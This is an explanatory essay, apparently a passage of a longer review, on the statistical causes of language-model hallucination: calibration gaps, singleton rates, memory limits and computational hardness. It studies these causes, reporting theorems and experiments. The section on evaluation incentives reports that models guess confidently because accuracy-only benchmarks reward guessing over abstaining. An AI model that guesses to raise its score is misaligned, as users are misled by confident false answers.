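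According to Błasiok and colleagues, a trained model is guaranteed to be calibrated if no simple adjustment of its predictions can reduce its loss on new data by much. They expect modern neural networks to meet this condition, because a network could make such an adjustment with a few additional layers, and training would normally have found the improvement already. Older image classifiers fitted small data sets almost perfectly and were poorly calibrated, whereas language models train on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on training data and new data.

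They also show that if simple adjustments could reduce the cross-entropy loss by at most $g$, then a smoothed version of the calibration error is at most $\sqrt{g/2}$. For example, a possible reduction of 0.02 nats (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits) allows a smoothed calibration error of up to 0.1.

### How strong is the pull?

The same square-root relation holds for $\delta$, and it weakens the argument from the slope. The best choice of $s$ makes the model's total for the texts above the threshold equal to their true share. Write $a$ for $p(\mathcal{T})$ and $b$ for $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})$. The loss saved is then

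$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\ge\; 2\delta^2$$

by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. A gap of 0.1 might thus cost the model only about 0.02 nats per output. The table gives the exact saving for models whose texts above the threshold make up 0.8 of the training distribution, as in the birthday language.

| Model's total above the threshold | $\delta$ | $2\delta^2$ | Loss saved by the best rescaling (nats) |
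|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.072 | 0.429 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.080 | infinite |

The calibrated birthday model has a loss of about 8.1 nats per sentence, so correcting a gap of 0.1 would improve it by roughly half a percent at most. In a 500-word text, a reduction of 0.02 nats is only 0.00004 nats per word. Training on a huge corpus may still achieve improvements this small, but this isn't guaranteed. A gap of 0.1 is enough to halve the lower bound for birthdays. Pretraining rules out the memoriser, the extreme case of a model whose outputs never fall below the threshold, much more firmly than it rules out a moderate gap.

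The inequality also gives an upper bound on $\delta$ for a model with a good loss, but the bound is weak for long texts. The rescaling can't lower the loss by more than the model's total excess loss over the perfect model, so $\delta$ is at most the square root of half that excess. If a model is within 0.001 nats of perfect on each word, $\delta$ is at most 0.02 for a one-word answer and 0.5 for a 500-word text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about the entropy of long outputs, which is the average negative log probability a model gives to its own text. The paper's worst-case bound on the entropy error grows faster than the length of the text, so even a model with a small excess loss may have a large entropy error over a long output.

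There is also the question of whether a model can carry out the rescaling at all, given that it produces one word at a time. Let $g$ be the probability, given the words so far, that the finished text will be above the threshold. To rescale whole texts by $s$, the model has to multiply the probability of each possible next word by

$$\frac{1 + (s-1)\,g_{\text{after the word}}}{1 + (s-1)\,g_{\text{before the word}}}$$

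It must therefore be able to estimate $g$ as it goes along. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for adjustments to a model's confidence in its most likely answer, and show that a small addition to the model suffices if the model can predict its own distribution of answers, even if it can't identify the right one. Predicting that distribution seems easy for a question about a birthday, where the model only has to recognise whether its answers will concentrate on one date. It is harder for a long calculation, where the model can't predict its answer until it has done the calculation.

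### What have researchers measured?

The preprint's main evidence is a pair of histograms from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. They show how often GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were right at each level of probability the model gave them, before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs). The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward. Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models' probabilities for the options in multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were often well calibrated.

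Both results are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern questions that Theorem 2 handles poorly. With four options and one right answer, the theorem's set-size correction is already 1/3. Theorem 4 handles such questions better and doesn't need calibration. The histograms therefore support the general idea that pretraining produces calibration, but not the specific assumption of calibration on questions with hundreds of possible answers.

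In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. On questions where a calibrated model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time, that answer is right for 70 percent of the questions. The researchers used open-ended questions from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The smallest base models were about as well calibrated as the largest.

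Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were too confident. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that this depends on the kind of post-training. The version trained further on example responses, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, was better calibrated than the version then trained on preferences between responses. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models. On school mathematics problems, a base model's most common answer was nearly always right, but the model gave that answer much less than 100 percent of the time.

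Good results on this test don't guarantee a small $\delta$. Suppose that for each birthday question, a model gives one date a probability of 0.7, and that date is right for 70 percent of the people. It gives the remaining 0.3 to a second date, which is always wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated on its most likely answer. But both probabilities are far above the threshold of 1/364, so the model's total probability above the threshold is 1, while the true share is 0.7, which makes $\delta$ 0.3.

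Studies of whole texts support the assumption less. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the entropy of each successive word generated by GPT-2 and by an older type of neural network. In a calibrated model, that entropy would stay constant, but it drifted as the text got longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared the entropy of generated text with the loss on human text for models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models were miscalibrated, and larger ones accumulated error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

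The entropy test is closely related to $\delta$. It compares the average log probability the model gives human texts with the average it gives its own, while $\delta$ compares the shares of human and generated texts whose probability is above one threshold. If the averages differ, the shares must differ at some thresholds, though not necessarily at $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. In past work that Cao describes, entropy per word rises as generated text gets longer. A model with this fault gives its own texts lower probabilities, on average, than it gives human texts, so at some thresholds it produces too little text above and too much below. A gap in that direction doesn't weaken the version of the lower bound that keeps the sign of the difference.

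Miao and Kearns (2025) come closer to measuring $\delta$ itself in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They built the training distribution themselves, so they could compute Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration measure exactly. It is at least $\delta$ if the threshold falls on the boundary between two of the measure's groups. They applied it to models that predict each word from the one before, trained on 10,000 film facts, and to small T5 and GPT-2 models trained further on synthetic biographies.

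The word-pair models have the same problem that Błasiok and colleagues found in logistic regression. Such a model minimises the cross-entropy loss among all models of its kind, but it cannot rescale the probabilities of whole texts. When nearly all the facts in the training data occurred only once, about half of the output was false. Kalai and Vempala's bound implies that the share of false output from a calibrated model should have been close to 100 percent, so if their assumptions hold for this data, the miscalibration must have been about 0.5.

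The evidence for recent commercial models comes from their behaviour. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA test, with instructions that explained the scoring. When the scoring was equivalent to gaining one point for each right answer and losing three for each wrong one, answering was worthwhile only with more than 75 percent confidence. All four models scored below zero, so fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right, and each would have scored higher by never answering.

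All of these studies measured quantities related to $\delta$ rather than $\delta$ at the theorem's threshold. Kalai and colleagues describe the auditor's estimate of $\delta$ but don't report a value. Good evidence that base models are calibrated on short factual answers makes a small $\delta$ plausible for birthdays. The assumption that $\delta$ is small is much less secure for long texts.

### Two models with the same gap

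A large $\delta$ allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model that only repeats the 800 birthdays it has learned never errs, and its $\delta$ is 0.2. Suppose a second model gives these 800 their correct probability of 1/1,000 each and spreads the remaining 0.2 over wrong dates, one for each of the other 200 people. All of its output is above the threshold too, so its $\delta$ is also 0.2.

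| Model | IIV error rate | $\delta$ | Bound from Theorem 1 | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly about the 200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.1995 |
| States only the 800 known birthdays | 0.100 | 0.2 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Asserts one wrong date for each of the 200 | 0.100 | 0.2 | −0.002 | 0.2 |

The last two models also have almost the same IIV error rate, and both have an infinite cross-entropy loss because they assign zero probability to the 200 missing truths. Nothing in the theorem distinguishes them, yet one is never wrong and the other is wrong a fifth of the time. The theorem rules out a model with an IIV error rate of 0.1, a small $\delta$ and no errors, but it doesn't determine how often a model with a large $\delta$ is wrong.

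The *Nature* article argues that aligned models shouldn't hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". That is right for facts a model can't know, but a poorly calibrated model can still hallucinate, so poor calibration after post-training isn't evidence that hallucinations have gone down. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models are overconfident, which makes them look more like the model that asserts wrong dates than the one that keeps to what it knows.

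Experiments by Miao and Kearns also suggest that miscalibration can reduce hallucination. They deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples. In one T5 model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false output by about 40 percent. Miao and Kearns think repetition helps by moving probability from uncertain statements to ones the model has learned well, as in the model that states only known birthdays. But in two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end of training increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start reduced it, by 8 to 10 percent.

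### Always choosing the likeliest output

Many systems favour probable words or always pick the most probable one, instead of sampling from the model's full distribution. The theorem still applies, but $\hat{p}$ must then be the distribution of the outputs the system produces. The slope argument no longer gives a reason to expect a small $\delta$, because pretraining adjusts the model's original probabilities, not those of the system's outputs.

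If the evenly guessing model always chooses its likeliest answer when users ask about all 1,000 people, it gives the 800 known dates and one arbitrary date for each of the other 200. It then behaves almost exactly like the model that asserts wrong dates. The gap rises from zero to about 0.2, and the error rate stays at about 20 percent.

Choosing the most likely answer reduces errors when the model has partial knowledge. Suppose that, for each person, it gives one date a probability of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining dates, and the favoured date is right for 70 percent of the people. The model is calibrated, with a $\delta$ of zero. If it samples its answers, it is right about 49 percent of the time, because it chooses the favoured date 70 percent of the time and that date is correct 70 percent of the time. If it always gives the favoured date, its error rate falls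 from about 51 to 30 percent, but $\delta$ rises to 0.3.

Truncation, another common method, discards improbable words before sampling, one word at a time. If it could discard whole texts below the threshold, the evenly guessing model would state only the 800 birthdays it knows and make no errors. But once the model has begun a sentence about a person whose birthday it hasn't learned, all the dates are about equally probable, and nearly all those left after truncation are wrong. Cao describes truncation as the standard remedy for errors that accumulate in long texts, but says it makes the output less varied and raises the loss. Cao also proves that a system could in theory reduce the entropy without raising the loss if it had a tool to predict a text's future entropy.

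### Is hallucination unavoidable?

It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Even this is a little too strong as a claim about every base model, since it requires that $\delta$ be small and that there be facts the model can't learn. In practice, both conditions are likely to hold for obscure birthdays.

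The database avoids errors but has a large $\delta$. Suppose it contains 800 of the 1,000 birthdays, users ask about everyone equally often, and the training distribution always gives a date. For a fifth of the questions, the database answers "I don't know" with probability 1 and the training distribution gives that answer with probability 0, so the database's $\delta$ is 0.2.

In another sense of the word, this system is perfectly calibrated. It gives 800 answers with certainty, all of them right, and responds "I don't know" to the remaining questions. In the talk, Vempala uses the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that abstains whenever its confidence is below a given target. Such a model can still have a large $\delta$, because $\delta$ compares its output with text by people who knew the answers, and the two must differ wherever the model lacks an answer and abstains. A base model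 that imitates the writers' confidence without having their knowledge will produce dates instead of abstaining.

Abstaining may not require a very capable model. In the post that accompanied the preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to determine how confident it should be. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. This fits the finding that small base models are about as well calibrated as large ones.

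Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Developers who select models by such rankings will tend to select the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

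### Innovation in place of calibration

If a large $\delta$ is compatible with both no errors and many, some other property must separate the two cases. Das and Srivastava propose innovation, the probability a model gives to unseen statements. Suppose the training data contain the 800 known birthdays and none of the other 200. The model that states only the 800 has an innovation rate of zero, while the model that asserts 200 wrong dates and the one that guesses evenly both have a rate of 0.2. In all three cases innovation predicts the error rate almost exactly, without reference to calibration.

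Innovation is also a weaker condition than calibration. A perfectly calibrated model must give some probability to every statement in the training distribution, so it innovates if any of those statements is missing from the training data. A model can also innovate without being calibrated, as the one with 200 wrong dates does. Das and Srivastava replace the single step from calibration to hallucination with two steps, from calibration to innovation and from innovation to hallucination, and only the first requires calibration.

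The second step comes with a rate. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements, $|U|$ the number of statements outside the training data, and $\eta$ the accepted risk that the bound fails. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

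In the birthday language, $K$ is 1,000 and $|U|$ is 364,200. With $\eta$ at 5 percent, at least 94.5 percent of the innovation would have to be false. But the assumption doesn't quite hold, because the wrong dates for the 800 known people are certainly false, while each date for the other 200 has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Das and Srivastava also prove a version that lets some statements be more likely than average, here by a factor of about 5. For an innovation rate of 0.2, its lower bound on the hallucination rate is 14.5 percent, and the actual rate is about 20 percent for both models that innovate.

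A test of the idea used simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the share of rejected texts closely followed the share of new texts. This is a limited test of hallucination because it measures whether a text makes sense as a review, not whether it is true.

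Modern language models often write true sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, so their innovation rate could be far above their hallucination rate. Das and Srivastava also tried counting a text as new only if its meaning differs enough from every training text, and got similar results for the simple models. They leave open whether the relationship holds for modern models, and suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

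## Which causes of classification error reappear as causes of hallucination?

By Theorem 1, a high IIV error rate implies a high generation error rate, but the theorem does not specify what makes the IIV error rate high. Learning theory offers several causes. The training data may contain too little information to identify the right classifier (estimation error). The family of classifiers may contain no good one, however much data there is (approximation error). A classifier may also lack the memory to store its training data, or the time to compute an answer. Each of these puts a lower bound on the IIV error rate.

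### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues study missing information in a simplified setting of arbitrary facts. Each question $c$ has a finite set of possible answers, $\mathcal{R}_c$, such as the 365 dates for a birthday. They draw the correct answer $a_c$ uniformly at random from this set, independently for each question. In the training distribution, the response to $c$ is $a_c$ with probability $\alpha_c$ and an abstention otherwise. Both $a_c$ and the abstention are valid, and the other members of $\mathcal{R}_c$ are errors.

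Learning theory measures how much data a problem can require by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples for which every combination of labels is possible. For the birthdays of 1,000 people, it is 1,000. If one date is picked for each person, any subset of those 1,000 claims could be true, so knowing whether 999 of them are true reveals nothing about the last.

Suppose the training data never give one particular person's birthday. The trained model then can't depend on that birthday, so nothing changes if we imagine that the random draw takes place only after training has finished. By then the classifier already accepts some number $k$ of the 365 dates. The correct date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the classifier misses it with probability $1 - k/365$. A randomly chosen wrong date is also equally likely to be any of the 365, so the classifier accepts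 it with probability $k/365$. The expected error rate on this person is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{k}{365}\right) + \frac{k}{365}\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $k$. No training algorithm or network can do better on average than a coin toss.

The expected IIV error rate over all questions is therefore at least half the missing mass, the probability that a new training example answers a question that the existing data do not answer. Alan Turing estimated the missing mass as the share of examples whose item occurs exactly once, since each of those would have been new if it had come last.

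Suppose the training data consist of 1,609 sentences, each giving the birthday of a person drawn at random from the 1,000. On average, about 200 people never appear, so the missing mass is about 0.2. About 322 people appear exactly once, and 322/1,609 is also about 0.2. We can therefore estimate the missing mass by counting the people who appear once, without knowing the whole distribution, which we would need to calculate it directly.

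Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, ignoring abstentions, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Theorem 3 states that in the world of arbitrary facts, any training algorithm produces a model that satisfies, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|}$$

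The second and last terms on the right come from Theorem 2. The third allows for chance in the sample and in the facts themselves. The theorem also gives an upper bound. An efficient algorithm exists that produces a calibrated model which, again with a probability of at least 99 percent, satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c|\mathcal{E}_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

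The table shows both bounds for birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2 and no calibration gap.

| Training examples $N$ | Sampling term in the lower bound | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The lower bound is useless with 10,000 examples and becomes positive only at about 330,000. The sampling term is very conservative. It is about 2 for the 1,609 sentences, although the number of people those sentences leave out would rarely differ from 200 by more than 30. The theorem is therefore informative only for large collections of similar facts, but pretraining data contain many such collections.

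The model behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training data and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers to the other questions. On every question, it abstains at the same rate as the training distribution. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues show that its calibration gap is zero at every threshold. They assume, in the model's favour, that it has the correct abstention rate even for questions it has never seen. But the upper bound shows that calibration alone doesn't force a model to err much more often than the singleton rate. If a calibrated model errs more often on such facts, missing information can't be the whole explanation.

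The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the pretraining data, divided by the number of training examples rather than the number of different facts. If 100 birthdays appear once and another 100 appear nine times each, half of the birthdays appear once, but the singleton rate is only 10 percent. This makes the rate easy to misread in the *Nature* article, which says that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

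The memorising model answers correctly for all the singletons, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model gets them wrong. The memorising model's errors concern people who don't appear in the data at all, and the singletons only indicate how often such people will come up.

Kalai and Vempala proved a similar theorem in 2024 for a setting without prompts or abstentions. Their theorem assumed a limit on the probability of any single fact and didn't use a classifier. Theorem 3 doesn't need the limit, because a question common enough to distort the estimate will almost certainly have an answer in the training data. Its proof first shows that twice the IIV error rate is at least the singleton rate minus the sampling term, and then applies Theorem 2.

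Models rarely get most country capitals wrong, which fits the theorem. These capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero. The date of death of someone with a single published obituary is a typical singleton, as are many details in the minutes of town meetings. Real facts have some structure, however. For example, someone who knows one twin's birthday also knows the other's. Where such patterns exist, a classifier can do better than chance on facts it hasn't seen, so the minimum hallucination rate is lower.

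### Models that cannot represent the rule

More data doesn't help if the family of classifiers a developer is using doesn't include the right one. Suppose the valid examples fill a disc, the errors fill a ring of equal area around it, and the only available classifiers are straight lines. The best line mislabels 39 percent of the examples, although a circle would separate them perfectly. The lowest error rate in a family $\mathcal{G}$ is called $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$. For a family of language models, $\mathcal{G}$ contains a classifier for every combination of parameter values and threshold. Theorem 2 implies that every model in the family has a generation error rate of at least $2\,\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$, minus the usual corrections for set sizes and calibration.

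Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues use them to show how a model's limits can cause errors. Their example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two possible completions, "her mind" and "his mind". Only the completion that matches the pronoun counts as valid in this example. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability $q$ after each. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ after "She" and $q$ after "He", which averages to one half.

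The reduction gives the same result. The IIV problem has four equally likely examples, one for each combination of the two prompts and two completions. Any classifier built from a trigram model must give "her mind" the same label after both prompts, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of "his mind", so the family's best IIV error rate is one half. With two options, Theorem 4 gives a lower bound equal to that rate, so every trigram model has a generation error rate of at least one half.

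In this case the training data contain all the information the model needs. A model that counted which words follow each eight-word context could learn the rule, but it would need far too much data. Modern networks avoid this problem because they can use a distant word without storing every context separately.

Letter counting may be a more recent example. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, sometimes answering 6 or 7. Researchers call such errors intrinsic hallucinations because they contradict the prompt, whereas a wrong birthday contradicts the training data or the outside world.

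Language models process text in chunks called tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K for DEEPSEEK, so they don't receive the individual letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task than V3, assuming the two had similar training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply the inequality, because they didn't calculate the lowest possible error rate for V3's model family. They also distinguish model families that can't represent a concept from families that can, but where training produced a poor fit. The lowest possible error rate sets a floor only in the first case, and comparing R1 with V3 doesn't establish which case applies to V3.

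Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a publication usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year, and two named the wrong university.

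Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2024 that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about references or arithmetic, and that different architectures or learning algorithms might reduce them. The *Nature* article suggests that poor representations could be the cause, because a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles compiled from the same text. Theorem 3 supports part of this reasoning, since its upper bound shows that a model with perfect memory could usually avoid hallucinating about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. But Kalai and colleagues didn't measure the singleton rate for references, and "poor representation" could refer to several faults.

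### Too little memory for the facts

One possible cause is limited memory. The memorising model in Theorem 3 stores every answer exactly, but a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to do so. Guo and Li studied how best to use limited memory. To isolate this problem, they assumed a closed world, in which the training data contain every fact and any other claim counts as false. The facts are a random selection from a very large number of plausible claims. The model stores a limited number of bits about the facts, then gives any claim a confidence between 0 and 1.

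Computer scientists call this membership testing. A well-known solution is the Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognises every member of a set but occasionally accepts a non-member.

Suppose 1,000 of a billion plausible claims are true. An exact record of which ones are true takes about 21 bits per true claim. A model with only 10 bits per true claim could store a little under half of them exactly and leave out the rest, or it could recognise all 1,000 but also accept some false claims.

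We can estimate how many false claims the model accepts under this second option by imagining a long numbered list of random tests, each of which accepts any given claim with probability $q$. Each test accepts all $n$ facts with probability $q^n$, so the first one to do so is at around number $1/q^n$ on the list. Writing down that number takes about $n\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, $q$ is 1/1,024. The model then recognises all 1,000 facts, but it also accepts about 977,000 false claims.

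Guo and Li's theorem shows that no method can beat this when facts are very rare among plausible claims. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's confidence in facts and $\mu_N$ its distribution in false claims. For given limits on the two kinds of error, the smallest possible memory per fact, in bits, is

$$\min_{\mu_K,\,\mu_N} \text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

where the minimum covers all pairs of distributions within those limits. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. More memory allows the model to give facts and false claims more clearly different scores.

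Guo and Li then calculated the best scores under the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the only optimum, the model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a share $q$ of the false claims that same confidence, and gives the rest zero. This requires $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact, as in the random tests. If the average losses on facts and on false claims count equally, the best confidence is $1/(1+q)$. With 10 bits per fact, the model is 99.9 percent confident in all 1,000 facts and in 977,000 falsehoods.

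A model that forgot half the facts would do worse under this loss. It couldn't distinguish the forgotten facts from the false claims, and giving a forgotten fact zero confidence would make the loss infinite, so it would have to give some confidence to every claim it didn't remember. A stricter threshold doesn't help the optimal model either, because any threshold that excludes the 977,000 falsehoods also excludes all the facts.

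A model can therefore make errors about facts it has seen. It may recognise someone's correct birthday but be equally confident in a few wrong dates. This could also help explain invented references if the model has too little memory to tell real titles from similar ones, although Guo and Li don't test this.

Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as facts. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, far too little for exact storage, which would take about 58 bits per string. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The difference between the two sets of scores, measured in bits, was about 12 percent larger than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates, so the networks were close to the optimum.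 When the training loss gave facts more weight, the networks recognised them more reliably but also accepted many more false strings.

Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 items, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). In all twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. The model's earlier training made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off, even for real ISBNs.

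Even a model with billions of parameters can run short of memory. Guo and Li argue that training methods discourage pure memorisation, and that language and reasoning skills take up capacity first because they reduce the loss more. In the fine-tuning runs, the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. Letting a model look facts up in an external source avoids the limit.

The memory theorem concerns how often a model accepts false claims, not how often it generates them. As with popular misconceptions, the first rate can be tiny while the second is large. With 10 bits per fact, the IIV error rate is at least about 0.05 percent, so Theorem 1 gives a lower bound of about 0.1 percent on a calibrated model's generation error rate. Yet if the model generated all the claims it accepts equally often, its $\delta$ would still be zero and 99.9 percent of its output would be false.

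Guo and Li's networks also learned from labelled false claims, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. Their results show the best a model with limited memory can do, but not how much of a chatbot's hallucination comes from a lack of memory.

Adding facts to the training text reduces errors from missing information by lowering the missing mass, but it can increase errors from limited memory because all the facts share that memory. A model with 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts can recognise them all while accepting about 0.1 percent of false claims. With 2,000 facts, it has only 5 bits for each, and the share of false claims it accepts rises to about 3 percent.

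### Learning rules uses memory too

Real knowledge combines arbitrary facts with rules for deriving new ones. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned the rule doesn't need to store the last fact separately, but it still has to store the other two. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) extends the memory argument to this mix of facts and rules. Guo also coauthored the membership-testing theorem.

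They first confirm the earlier result by another route and make the effect of forgetting explicit. Suppose a model's scores contain at most $R$ nats of information per fact, and it recognises a share $\alpha$ of the facts. When facts are rare among plausible claims, it must accept at least a share

$$\exp\left(-\frac{R + h(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

of the false claims, where $h(\alpha) = -\alpha\ln\alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$. With 10 bits per fact, or 6.9 nats, a model that recognises every fact must accept at least one false claim in 1,024. If it may miss 10 percent of the facts, the minimum falls to about one in 3,200. Forgetting some facts therefore reduces the number of falsehoods it accepts, but not to zero.

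For a world with rules, Xu and colleagues divide everything that a model retains about its training data into three parts: information about the rules, information about the "atomic" facts that the rules can't supply, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. The last part has no factual value, but it uses up memory. Let $C$ be the model's total information, $C_{\text{rule}}$ the minimum needed to recover the rules, $C_{\text{gen}}$ the minimum implied by the difference between its performance on training data and on new data, and $n_1$ the number of atomic facts. A model that recognises every atomic fact must then accept at least a share

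$$\exp\left(-\frac{C - C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{gen}}}{n_1}\right)$$

of false atomic claims. Suppose a model has 10,000 bits for 1,000 atomic facts. If the rules take up none of this, the minimum is one in 1,024. If they take up 3,000 bits, it is one in 128. A model can therefore learn the rules perfectly, perform equally well on new data, and still hallucinate about atomic facts.

The mixture of training data also matters. Xu and colleagues analyse a deliberately simple model that fits a single bell curve to both atomic facts and facts derived from rules. A larger share of derived facts moves the curve towards those facts, so the model recognises more of them and fewer atomic facts. To recognise most facts of both kinds, the model has to accept a wide range of values, which includes falsehoods even with the best mixture.

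Transformers with about 0.7 to 18 million parameters were then trained on artificial networks of relations. Small and medium-sized models usually accepted the fewest false atomic claims with an intermediate mixture. When the number of rules rose from 16 or 256 to 6,400, models of the same size generally accepted more false claims, although the number of training facts stayed the same. Larger models were less affected.

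These results fit the theory, but the experiments didn't measure how much information the models devoted to rules and facts. The test was also very strict because its threshold was low enough to accept every true fact, so a single badly learned fact could greatly increase the number of false claims it accepted. Similarly, the theory's bound for a world with rules applies only to models that recognise every atomic fact.

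Unlike Theorem 3, both memory results explain errors that remain when the training data are complete, and neither assumes that the model is calibrated. However, they concern the acceptance of false claims, so applying them to generation requires a further argument such as Theorem 1.

### Answers that take too long to compute

Sometimes the training data determine the right answer and the model can represent the rule behind it, but no practical algorithm can find that rule. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues use encryption as an example. The training data consist of questions such as "What is the decryption of $h$?" with the correct messages as answers, all encrypted with the same secret key. Unlike birthdays, these answers follow a compact rule, since anyone with the key can decrypt every message. With enough examples, only the right key will fit them all, but a 128-bit key has about $3.4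 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, far too many to try.

If the encryption is secure, no efficient classifier can tell a correct decryption from a random one much better than a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier $\beta$-breaks the encryption if its error rate is at most $(1-\beta)/2$. If the classifier made from a language model does not do so, its IIV error rate is above $(1-\beta)/2$, and Theorem 2 gives

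$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{M}| - 1} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible messages. With a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a very large number of messages, a calibrated model gives a wrong decryption at least 99 percent of the time.

This argument needs two assumptions that the general theorem, Theorem 2, does not. First, training the model and calculating its probabilities must both be feasible, because encryption is secure only against efficient attacks. Theorem 2 holds however long the calculation takes. Second, there must be too many messages for the model to memorise all the pairs. Under these assumptions, even a far more capable AI system couldn't reliably decrypt the messages without the key. The example is artificial, but it shows that more data and a larger model won't always remove the lower bound on errors.

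### Unfamiliar questions and false training text

Kalai and colleagues mention two further causes but treat neither formally. One is distribution shift, when users' questions differ from the training data. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training data and which some models may get wrong. Distribution shift might also contribute to the letter-counting errors, but Kalai and colleagues consider a poor model the more important factor because reasoning models count correctly. They give no lower bound on the IIV error rate under distribution shift, and such a bound would depend on how users' questions differ from the training data.

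Errors in training data are another cause of both classification error and hallucination. Classifiers learn from wrong labels, and language models repeat false statements from their training text. Post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

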